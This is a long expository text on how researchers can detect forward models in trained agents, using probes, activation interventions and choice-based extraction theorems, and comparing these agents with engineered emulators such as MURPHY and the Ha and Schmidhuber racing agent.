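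In the equivalent experiment, a network would control a simulated arm with delayed feedback. The arm would move slowly to the right until a target appeared. At that moment, the experimenter would briefly switch off the units that seem to update the hand's estimated position from recent commands, leaving the delayed sensory signals intact.

The simulated arm of Shahbazi and colleagues suits this test because its visual feedback is delayed by 70 milliseconds and its muscle signals by 20. Suppose the hand is moving to the right at 30 cm per second. If the network relies on vision after the intervention, it should reach as if the hand were 2.1 cm behind its true position, or 0.6 cm behind if it relies on muscle signals. The error should reverse direction when the hand moves left and disappear when the hand is still. Switching off the same number of other units should not produce this pattern.

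An experimenter could also use a network to settle a question that Miall and colleagues left open. The pulses may have frozen the brain's estimate or forced the brain to rely on old sensory information. If the experimenter keeps the units off for longer, a frozen estimate will fall further behind the hand, while the error from old sensory information will stay about the same.

The networks in the Sokoban and chess studies see the current board before every move and have no delay to make up for, so those studies are not versions of this experiment.

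### Edits that create abnormal activations

An edit can produce the expected behaviour even if the agent doesn't normally use the prediction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This may be harmless if the abnormal part doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these may happen to produce the expected behaviour.

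Suppose the toy hand's network moves the hand backward whenever one activation exceeds 15, which never happens in normal use. An experimenter changes the predicted position from 7.5 to 12 and expects the hand to move back towards its target at 10. The edit also pushes that activation above 15, so the hand moves back even if the network doesn't use the prediction.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, we don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason. Activations far from normal are a warning sign, but they can't settle the question on their own because some abnormal edits are harmless. In the Sokoban agent, very weak edits did little and very strong ones succeeded less often, which Bush and colleagues attribute to abnormal activations.

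One remedy is to make several small edits and check each response. If the experimenter sets the predicted position to 6, 7, 8 and 9, the commands should be 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. An accidental pathway is unlikely to reproduce this whole pattern.

Another way to change the prediction is to substitute activations from a real run in which the prediction was different, as in the chess studies. This is safer than adding an arbitrary amount, but activations from two boards can still form a combination the network has never encountered.

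An experimenter can remove information by erasing only the network's memory of it. Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero but let the network recompute the channel from the current board, which kept the activations closer to normal. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

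### Backup routes

An agent may use a prediction even if removing it doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the network may hold a second copy or quickly recompute it.

Suppose the toy hand's network holds two copies of the predicted position, 7.5, and normally uses their average. If the experimenter deletes one copy and the network relies on the other, the command stays at 1.25. Overwriting one copy with 6 reveals more, because the average becomes 6.75 and the command rises to about 1.6. Overwriting both raises the command to 2, which is the full effect.

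The chess results may include cases like this. Jenner and colleagues cut one connection that carries information back from the player's following move, which had a large effect in just over 10% of the puzzles they studied. They note that other attention heads may carry information the same way, so a small effect in the remaining puzzles doesn't show that the network didn't use the future move.

An experimenter can probe every layer for copies of the prediction and edit them all together. Because the network may recompute the prediction afterward, the experimenter can repeat the edit at every tick, or measure the first command after the edit, before new observations arrive. If the command still doesn't change, but the same edit changes the output of a separately trained probe, the agent probably doesn't use the prediction.

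## Recovering the forward model from behaviour alone

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations. If an agent can pursue many different goals, an experimenter can learn about its predictions without that access by making it choose between goals. Suppose a robot is about to try to grip a slippery mug ten times and must first bet on whether it will succeed more than seven times. Its bets at different thresholds show roughly how often the grip works.

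*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem. It proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent approximately determine every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, even for actions the agent would rarely choose. In a partly random environment, these probabilities together make up a forward model. This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, whose "model" can be just a policy.

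### The agent and its goals

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees the full state.

The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

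The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The proof uses only a small family of these goals, so it would still hold if the agent were incompetent at the rest.

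### Finding the switching point

In a made-up case, closing the gripper around the mug works with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- start with action a, then grip the mug successfully at most k times in N attempts
- start with action b, then grip it successfully more than k times in N attempts

After each attempt, the agent has to return to the starting position and try again. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it can only pick the more likely alternative. Its first action shows which one it has picked. The table gives the chances for ten attempts.

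| Threshold k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | b |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | b |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | a |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | a |

As the experimenter raises the threshold, an optimal agent switches from b to a at k* = 7, the median number of successes. The algorithm then estimates the probability as

(k* − ½) / N = 6.5 / 10 = 0.65

With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

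A worse agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, the agent may pick any alternative that is at least half as likely as the better one. Both choices are then acceptable at thresholds of 6 and 7, so the first switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

Richens and colleagues state the general error bound as

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

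where P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate and n is the maximum goal depth. N attempts correspond to a depth of 2N + 1. For the mug and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.05 with 100, so the actual errors of 0.05 and 0.005 are well within it.

For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks as depth increases. Even an agent that often fails at very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment. Rare outcomes are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound for ten attempts is 0.03, three times P, so the agent may have treated the outcome as impossible.

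### Agents with short or narrow goals

The method fails if the agent cares only about the result of its next action. Suppose its goal is to be holding the mug one step from now, and it closes the gripper instead of pushing the mug. We can infer only that closing the gripper is at least as likely to work as pushing. The two probabilities could be 0.7 and 0.1, or both could be 0.01.

If every action has the same effects, every policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever those effects are. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that the choices of an agent pursuing only immediate goals can't be used to bound any single transition probability. Such an agent may still have a forward model, but its choices don't have to reveal it.

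Many trained agents look further ahead but pursue only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an observer can learn from them. They assume that the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment, and that the agent has no memory and follows the best policy for a single reward function. With S states and A actions there are A^S possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which one the agent follows therefore provides

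log₂(A^S) = S log₂ A

bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent with one goal can do perfectly well and reveal very little about most of them.

Harwood and colleagues also consider the goals in the theorem by Richens and colleagues unnatural, and few agents do learn to bet on how often an action will succeed. However, Richens and colleagues point to several recent agents that can follow new goals written in the same formal language, and these would be good candidates for the method.

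### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the mug, ten successes in a row (2.8%) are less likely than two failures in a row (9%) but more likely than three (2.7%). The resulting estimate of the success probability is about 0.72.

The environment was randomly generated and had 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes from a given state. The amount of training data ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, and ten agents learned from each amount. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

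| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with the most experience, so a low average failure rate may be enough in practice.

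The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, but these agents were model-based. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is known to be there. It provides no evidence about whether a model-free agent would form one.

The errors in the table also level off as depth increases, probably because the remaining error comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the lowest error in the table.

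### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, the experimenter looks for the threshold at which the more frequent choice changes. This requires δ below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

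The bound also becomes looser. With N attempts it is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N

where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ). For the mug with δ = 0.2, this gives 0.37 with ten attempts and 0.08 with 100, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

A second extension covers agents that can't see the full state, but only if the goals still refer to the true states. The proof relies on the goals having no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually return to the right state as often as needed, even if it never detects that it has. Only the initial bet requires information about the transition probability. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and that penalising the agent for taking longer might make the result false.

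The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In an environment where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without any information about the transitions. This is a serious limitation when looking for a forward model, because forward models are most useful when observations are late or missing.

Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. The original goals cover every possible sequence of success and failure, which means 1,024 sequences for ten attempts. With the simpler goals, the error for an agent that doesn't randomise still shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)/N.

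### Whether the agent has the extracted model

Richens and colleagues conclude that learning a sufficiently general policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and that there is therefore no model-free path to general agents. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, but that agent would have learned the information about its environment during training.

They also see an advantage over probes, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. Their algorithm receives no data about the environment except the agent's choices, so the information in the model it recovers must come from the agent.

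The objection is that information in a policy isn't necessarily a model inside the agent. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it's unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game, and they don't treat perfect performance as proof of one.

The same objection applies to the mug. An agent could store a table of first actions, with b for thresholds up to 6 and a from 7 upwards. The algorithm would return 0.65, although the agent had never represented a probability. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so a table covering 100 thresholds for each would need 200,000 entries, which a large network could memorise. Storing one probability per transition would need only 2,000. That is a reason to expect training to favour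 storing probabilities, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They argue that the model must be encoded in the activations, because the activations determine the policy. But the extraction method compares the agent's choices across many different goals. When the network processes one goal, its activations may encode only the choice for that goal.

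The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the forward model is in a particular layer, that a linear probe could read it, or that the network predicts the next state as a step in choosing an action. It does make the search more promising, because a network that lacked the information couldn't have made those choices.

### Comparing errors in behaviour and activations

The two methods work best together when the agent's model is wrong. If the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, the algorithm recovers the model with its mistakes. For example, an agent that treats the grip as working half the time will switch at 50 in 100 attempts, although the true probability is 0.7.

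The experimenter can extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, then train a probe to read the true probabilities from the agent's activations. The experimenter should test the probe on transitions left out of its training, so that it can't pass by memorising which probability belongs to which state and action. The table shows two possible results for four made-up transitions.

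| True probability | Extracted from behaviour | Probe result 1 | Probe result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The second probe is more accurate, but the first is better evidence of a model that the agent uses, because it repeats the agent's mistakes even though it was trained to give the true values. The second probe may have found information that the agent ignores, or computed the probabilities itself. The experimenter should compare each probe's errors with the agent's, because accurate estimates will agree even if they come from different sources.

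If the algorithm recovers good probabilities but the probe finds none, the network may have memorised its answers or encoded the probabilities in a form the probe can't read. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe might succeed where their algorithm fails.

Shared errors can still be a coincidence of training. If the grip failed unusually often while the agent was learning, several parts of the network may have learned the same wrong value, including parts that don't affect its choices. An intervention can test whether the agent uses the value the probe finds. Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to them already assumes that it has one. But the experimenter can measure the response instead of assuming it.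 If the probe reads 0.5 for the mug and the experimenter changes this value to 0.7 inside the network, an agent that uses it should switch at 70 instead of 50.

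## How trained networks differ from engineered emulators

An engineer who builds a forward model into a robot decides where the model sits, what input it receives and what its output means, while someone who probes a trained network has to discover all of this. Engineered emulators are still a useful comparison because they show what a complete forward model can do.

### Combining an emulator with the senses

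Grush proposes in his emulation theory that the brain uses forward models, which he calls emulators, for movement, imagery and perception.

An emulator that runs on commands alone drifts from the body's actual state because small errors add up. Grush's main example therefore corrects it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements. The equation that Wolpert and colleagues used for thumb movements has the same form. A Kalman filter calculates the gain, K in that equation, from how reliable the prediction and the sensory signal are.

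For example, a forward model predicts that a hand is at 12 cm, and its errors have a variance of 4. A sensor with an error variance of 1 reads 14 cm. The gain is

K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

and the new estimate is

12 + 0.8 × (14 − 12) = 13.6 cm

The variance of this estimate is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, lower than the variance of either the prediction or the sensor. If the two errors are independent, no other gain gives a lower variance. A simple average of 12 and 14 would have a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.

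The cycle then repeats. If the next command moves the hand 3 cm and unpredictable disturbances add 0.7 to the variance, the new prediction is 16.6 cm with a variance of 1.5. The gain for the next reading falls to 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 because the new prediction is more reliable than the previous one.

With a gain of 1, the estimate is simply the sensor reading. If the gain is 0, the emulator runs on commands alone, and the variance in the example grows by 0.7 per step, from 0.8 to 7.8 after ten steps, for a typical error of about 2.8 cm. The filter calculates this growth along with the estimate, which gives the controller a measure of how far to rely on the prediction.

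Setting the gain to 0 and stopping the commands from reaching the muscles runs the emulator offline. Grush explains motor imagery this way, and he argues that the commands alone would not be enough. A pilot in a flight simulator sees the instruments respond, but a pilot who moves imaginary controls sees nothing change. Imagining a twist of the letter "b" takes the same command as imagining a twist of the letter "d", but the results look different because the emulator starts from a different state. A policy running without a body or an emulator is like the pilot with imaginary controls, since its commands have no consequences.

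An emulator also has to adjust as the body changes, for example when limbs grow or gears wear. Grush uses this to offer a possible explanation of phantom limbs, which some people still feel after an amputation. People whose limb was paralysed before the amputation often can't move the phantom, while people who lost the limb suddenly often can. Grush suggests that during the paralysis, the emulator learned that commands had no effect. It doesn't learn this after a sudden amputation, because it then gets no feedback, whereas a paralysed limb still sends feedback that it hasn't moved.

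### Two robots with models of themselves

Bartlett Mel's robot MURPHY (1988) learned its own emulator. As Grush describes it, the robot had an arm with a shoulder, elbow and wrist that moved in a single plane, and a camera pointed at the arm. The camera image appeared on a grid of 64 by 64 units. Each unit also received signals from neighbouring units and a copy of the motor command. While the arm moved, the units learned to predict what the camera would show next.

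At first, MURPHY reached for targets by trial and error, backing up whenever an obstacle blocked the arm. Once the grid had learned, MURPHY could search with the real arm and camera disconnected, using the usual commands to move an image of the arm across the grid. It tried different routes until one worked, and then the real arm carried out the whole movement in one go. Grush describes the method but gives no success rates.

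MURPHY's emulator had no component for the elbow angle or the position of the hand. A unit could represent part of the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next. Grush calls this a modal emulator because it predicts the signal of one sense. An amodal emulator would predict the state of the arm itself and could then compute the camera image from that state. Because MURPHY's emulator was modal, someone who probed its grid for a predicted elbow angle might find none that the robot had computed, even though the robot had a working forward model of its camera image.

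In a commentary published with Grush's article, Mark Wexler objects that modal emulators work only in special cases. When an object turns to reveal its hidden side, predicting the next image requires the object's three-dimensional shape as well as the present image and the command. MURPHY's flat workspace avoided this problem. A network that controls an arm in three dimensions would probably need something closer to an amodal emulator, or at least a memory of earlier views.

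Unlike MURPHY, which learned how its camera image changed, the four-legged robot in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) inferred the structure of its own body. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for body plans that would produce the same readings in simulation. To choose the next movement, the program looked for one for which the best candidate plans predicted different readings. After several rounds, it used the most accurate plan to design a gait in simulation, and the real robot used that gait to move forward.

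The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot's sensor readings no longer matched its self-model, so the program revised the model and designed a different gait to compensate. Because the self-model consisted of simulated body parts and joints, a person could see what the program had inferred about the damage without using a probe.

### Agents with a separately trained predictor

Some agents fall between these robots and a model-free agent. Their designers give them a component for prediction, but training determines what the numbers inside it mean. An influential early example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. Their agent played a car-racing game and had three parts, which they trained separately:

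- A network with about 4.3 million parameters compressed each image into 32 numbers.
- A recurrent network with about 422,000 parameters received these numbers and the action, and predicted a probability distribution for the next 32 numbers.
- A controller with 867 parameters chose the action.

The first two parts learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, without any reward. Only the controller learned from the score. It computed each of the three actions (steering, accelerating and braking) as just a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for the current image and the activations in the predictor's memory.

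| What the controller received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Current image | 632 ± 251 |
| Current image, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| Current image and the predictor's memory | 906 ± 21 |

A score of 900 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to the information about the future in the predictor's memory. However, a single image doesn't show the car's speed, and a recurrent network's memory could provide that information without the network having learned to predict. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the controller an untrained recurrent network of the same size. The controller also chose each action before the predictor received it, so the controller can't have been comparing the predicted results of different actions.

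The predictor could also run offline. Ha and Schmidhuber let the trained controller drive through images that the predictor generated. For another game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained a controller entirely inside the predictor and then transferred it to the real game.

Freeman and colleagues also put their predictor in a known place, but they used observational dropout to train it only through the agent's reward. Ha and Schmidhuber trained theirs by comparing each prediction with what happened next, which corrects errors whether or not they affect the reward.

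Some newer agents use a predictor only during training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes language-model agents that play text games and receive a reward only if they succeed. During training, the predictor predicts the results of different actions, and the policy learns partly from the estimated values of those results. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, this raised the success rate from 63.5% to 87.5% on a set of household tasks and from 39.3% to 52.9% on a set of science tasks.

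In an earlier test by the same researchers, the predictor got 99.7% of new observations exactly right when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when an action revealed objects the agent had not seen.

After training, the researchers remove the predictor and the policy acts alone. The policy may have learned to predict the result of each action, or it may only have learned which actions tend to succeed. Knowing where the predictor was during training doesn't help determine which it learned, so an experimenter would have to probe the policy as they would any other agent's.

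### Whether trained predictors follow the real dynamics

Even when a predictor is still part of the agent, knowing where it is doesn't show how accurate it is. *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, a study from October 2026, tested three designs with a built-in predictor. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct what it observes and to collect reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own encoding of the next observation, and the study added a planner afterwards.

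The tasks were simple: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers trained one version of each design on the true positions and velocities and another on images, with four training runs for each.

For the main test, they gave each model the start of an episode and the actions that followed, and let the predictor run on its own output. They then compared the predictor's encoding with the one the model computed from the real observations. Each task had 1,000 test episodes with random actions. The table gives the R² after ten steps on the cart-pole task.

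| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions and velocities | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Images | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Images and true velocities | 0.38 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Probes helped explain why images made prediction harder. Across the three tasks, they usually read positions accurately from the activations but read velocities less accurately, especially in models trained on images. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions and slightly improved LeWM's. DreamerV3's predictions got worse, perhaps because the velocities reached the part that encodes observations but not the part that predicts without observations.

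Besides the missing velocities, the format of the input was also a problem. When LeWM was trained on the true state, scrambled by a function that loses no information, it still solved the cart-pole task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. A network can therefore fail to learn the dynamics even when its input contains all the necessary information, if that input is in an awkward format.

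Accurate prediction often did not go with success at the task. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards from images despite predicting poorly. LeWM predicted much better from images but earned a reward of only 151 on the cart-pole task, compared with 757 from the true state. LeWM may not have predicted far enough ahead, because swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured its predictions. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward did not correlate significantly with prediction accuracy.

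To test TD-MPC2's predictor by itself, the researchers removed the parts that estimate reward, estimate value and choose actions, then planned using only the frozen predictor and a probe that translated its output into physical units. The versions with accurate predictions did as well as the complete agent. The versions trained on images of the pendulum and cart-pole did much worse, so the removed parts must have been compensating for the predictor's errors.

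According to the abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This seems too strong for LeWM trained on the true state, which solved the cart-pole task and still had an R² of 0.999 after 30 steps. But the study does show that an agent designed with a predictor can succeed even when that predictor is poor.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the learned predictor with the true simulator and gradually added noise to its transitions. The predictions and the reward got worse, but a probe could still read the present state perfectly (R² = 1).

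### Editing the state of a generative model

MURPHY could simulate a new situation once the right image was on its grid. Setting the state of a trained network is harder, because nobody chose how the network would represent that state. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, October 2026) tested when this can be done.

Researchers trained networks of about 25 million parameters to predict the next observation in two environments, Othello and Rayworld. In Rayworld, two discs moved at constant speed, and the network received only a row of pixels as input. The researchers then tried to change the state inside the network, by flipping one Othello piece or moving one disc, and checked whether the next prediction changed correctly.

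They used two main methods. In steering, they trained a probe to read the state and then shifted the activations until the probe read the new state. In the other, which they call an inverse map, they trained a small network to produce activations from a state, then overwrote all the activations at one layer with its output.

Their score compares the edited prediction with the correct observations before and after the change. If the prediction differs by 3 units from the old observation and by 1 from the new one, the score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of −1 means that the edit had no effect on an otherwise perfect prediction, and +1 means that it worked perfectly. For success, the researchers required a score of at least 0.4 and a reduction in the overall error.

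| Environment | Linear probe's score for reading the state | Steering with a linear probe | Steering with a nonlinear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Othello with a simpler placement rule | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
| Othello with simpler placement, no flipping | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello with standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
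| Rayworld | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.59 |

The probes could read the state in every environment, but this did not predict whether an edit would work. In the environment with standard placement and no flipping, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a piece's position determines its colour. The network therefore never has to represent colour separately, and changing what the probe reads has no useful effect on the network's predictions.

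The Rayworld network seems to work more like MURPHY. Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's activations through the network's output layer and found that a rough version of the next row of pixels appeared early and became clearer in later layers. They suggest that the network shifts its recent observations and refines the result, without first computing the discs' positions in space. The inverse map succeeded because it approximated this partly refined row of pixels.

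The researchers explain the difference by noting that accurate prediction requires a network to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different futures. To make more of the state matter for prediction, they changed the viewpoint from frame to frame and made the network compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint. In an eight-pixel version of Rayworld, this raised the score for linear steering from 0.21 to 0.55 and for nonlinear steering from −0.07 to 0.42. The improvement disappeared when the network could access its full history after receiving the viewpoint.

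These networks predict observations rather than choose actions, and the main tests cover only one step. But revealing an agent's goal late should have much the same effect as the changing viewpoint did in Rayworld.

The inverse map could also help when steering an agent with a probe fails. For the toy hand with delayed feedback, an experimenter could train a small network to turn a position into a layer's activations, then overwrite the layer with its output for 6 cm to set the predicted position to that value. But overwriting the whole layer also replaces the agent's other information, such as its record of recent commands.

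### Comparing the properties

The table compares emulators that engineers build into a robot, predictors that researchers train as a separate part of an agent, and forward models in agents trained only to act. "Shown" means the design or an experiment establishes the entry. "Inferred" means the entry is a reasonable conclusion from related results. "Unknown" means none of the studies described so far has tested it, although others may have.

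| Property | Engineered emulator | Separately trained predictor | Agent trained only to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A known component (shown) | A known network (shown) | In the recurrent layers of the Sokoban agent (shown, for part of a forward model); unknown for robot arms |
| Input for the command | A copy of the command (shown) | The action, though the prediction may respond to it wrongly (shown) | Separate weights for each move in Sokoban (shown); no input for candidate actions in OpenVLA-OFT (shown) |
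| Units and format | Known, such as centimetres or pixels (shown) | Unlabelled numbers that probes can partly translate (shown) | One number per square in Sokoban (shown); otherwise unknown |
| Training signal | Equations from engineers, or the observed results of commands (shown) | Errors in prediction, sometimes with reward (shown) | Reward or imitation (shown) |
| Coverage of states and actions | Wherever the equations or the robot's experience apply (inferred) | Worse where the training data lack variety (shown) | All four moves in Sokoban (shown); elsewhere, mainly what the task requires (inferred) |
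| Error over many steps | Grows without feedback, and a Kalman filter can estimate it (shown) | Ranges from very small to severe after ten steps (shown) | Unknown |
| Offline use | Planning a reach, as in MURPHY (shown) | Training a controller on generated images (shown) | Extending a plan before moving in Sokoban (shown); running on an experimenter's commands is unknown |
| Repair after a change of body | A new body plan and gait after damage (shown) | Retraining on new data (inferred) | Unknown |

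Most of what is known about agents trained only to act comes from Sokoban. Little is known about networks that control robot arms, because probing OpenVLA has not established what the network itself computes.

The training signal probably explains many of the other differences. An emulator can learn from every error in its predictions, while training by reward corrects only the errors that lead to worse actions. A forward model could therefore be accurate for the movements the agent usually makes and wrong for all others, and more practice at the same task might never correct this.

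How accurate an emulator must be also depends on its use. In another commentary on Grush's theory, Opher Donchin and Amir Raz point out that a forward model for controlling movement has to be fast but can be rough, since feedback soon corrects its errors, while one for imagery can be as slow as the body but has to be accurate. An agent that gets frequent feedback may therefore have a useful forward model whose predictions become poor after a few steps offline.

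An experimenter could test how an agent recovers from a change to its body by lengthening the forearm of a simulated arm and letting the agent continue training. If the agent relies on a forward model, its predictions should change as it relearns to reach, including predictions for movements it has not yet practised with the longer arm. If it has only learned new responses, it should recover only on movements similar to those it has practised. Good recovery on new movements would not prove that the agent has a forward model, because a policy can also generalise. The evidence would be better if a probe trained before the change also gave correct predictions for the longer arm.

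### When a predictor counts as a model

This comparison counts anything that makes the right predictions as an emulator, a definition Grush accepts for the purposes of control. Grush distinguishes two kinds. A lookup emulator stores commands with their results and returns the result of the closest stored case. An articulated emulator has a part for each important variable of the body, and these parts affect each other as the real variables do. For example, one group of neurons could represent the angle of the elbow and drive another group that represents the arm's inertia. Grush assumes that the brain's emulators are mostly articulated, but says this is an empirical question.

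An experimenter can test whether a trained network works more like a lookup table or an articulated emulator by using combinations of states and commands that were missing from its training. Suppose the toy hand's lookup table contains the results of moving from 4 cm and from 8 cm, but nothing in between. At 5 cm, the table would return the result for 4 cm, while an articulated emulator would add the command to the actual position. The Sokoban agent's kernels are closer to an articulated emulator, since the same weights move a box one square to the right wherever the box is.

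The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón argues that how an emulator works determines whether it represents anything. If it represents nothing, Grush's theory is about applied forces, not representation. Calvo Garzón presents Grush with a dilemma. A moving arm passes through every position between two points, but thought seems able to jump from one content to another. If an emulator can't make such jumps, Grush may have to give up articulated emulators, and the evidence about memory makes lookup tables an unattractive replacement. If the mathematics of dynamical systems lets an emulator make jumps, he thinks "representation" means little more than sensory input turning into neural output.

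Grush replies that the dilemma arises only if the brain has a single kind of emulator. The brain may have several, some continuous and others not, and some tasks may need none. This answers the dilemma well, but Calvo Garzón's more general point still applies to trained networks, as Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe table illustrates.

A further commentary on Grush's theory concerns how crude an emulator can be. When a fly turns, the world moves across its eyes, and its brain could cancel this signal with a rough copy of the turning command, scaled to about the right size. This would count as a prediction, but calling it a model of the fly's body and surroundings seems generous. An animal could also "predict" success simply by copying its goal. A probe on a trained agent could likewise find little more than a scaled copy of the agent's command.

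*The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes a higher standard that Andy Clark and Rick Grush set in 1999. Clark and Grush regard forward models as the simplest circuits that stand for something absent from the current sensory and motor signals, but they count a system as a thinker only if it can also consider options while decoupled from its surroundings. A forward model that can run separately from the body provides this ability. One robot that Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe distinguished passages from dead ends by simulating how it would drive through them.

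This standard is appealing because offline use separates prediction from reaction. A network that can produce the result of a command while the body stays still can't be getting that result from feedback. But the standard excludes forward models that only compensate for delay, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer consider broader definitions of cognition equally legitimate. When the question is only whether an agent has a forward model, it seems better to treat offline use as an additional ability.

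A separate location is even less essential. MURPHY's emulator could run offline even though it was not a separate module; the same grid displayed the camera's image and was used to imagine movements. A trained network could similarly use the same activations to perceive the present and predict the future, in which case an experimenter who looked only for a distinct module would miss its forward model.
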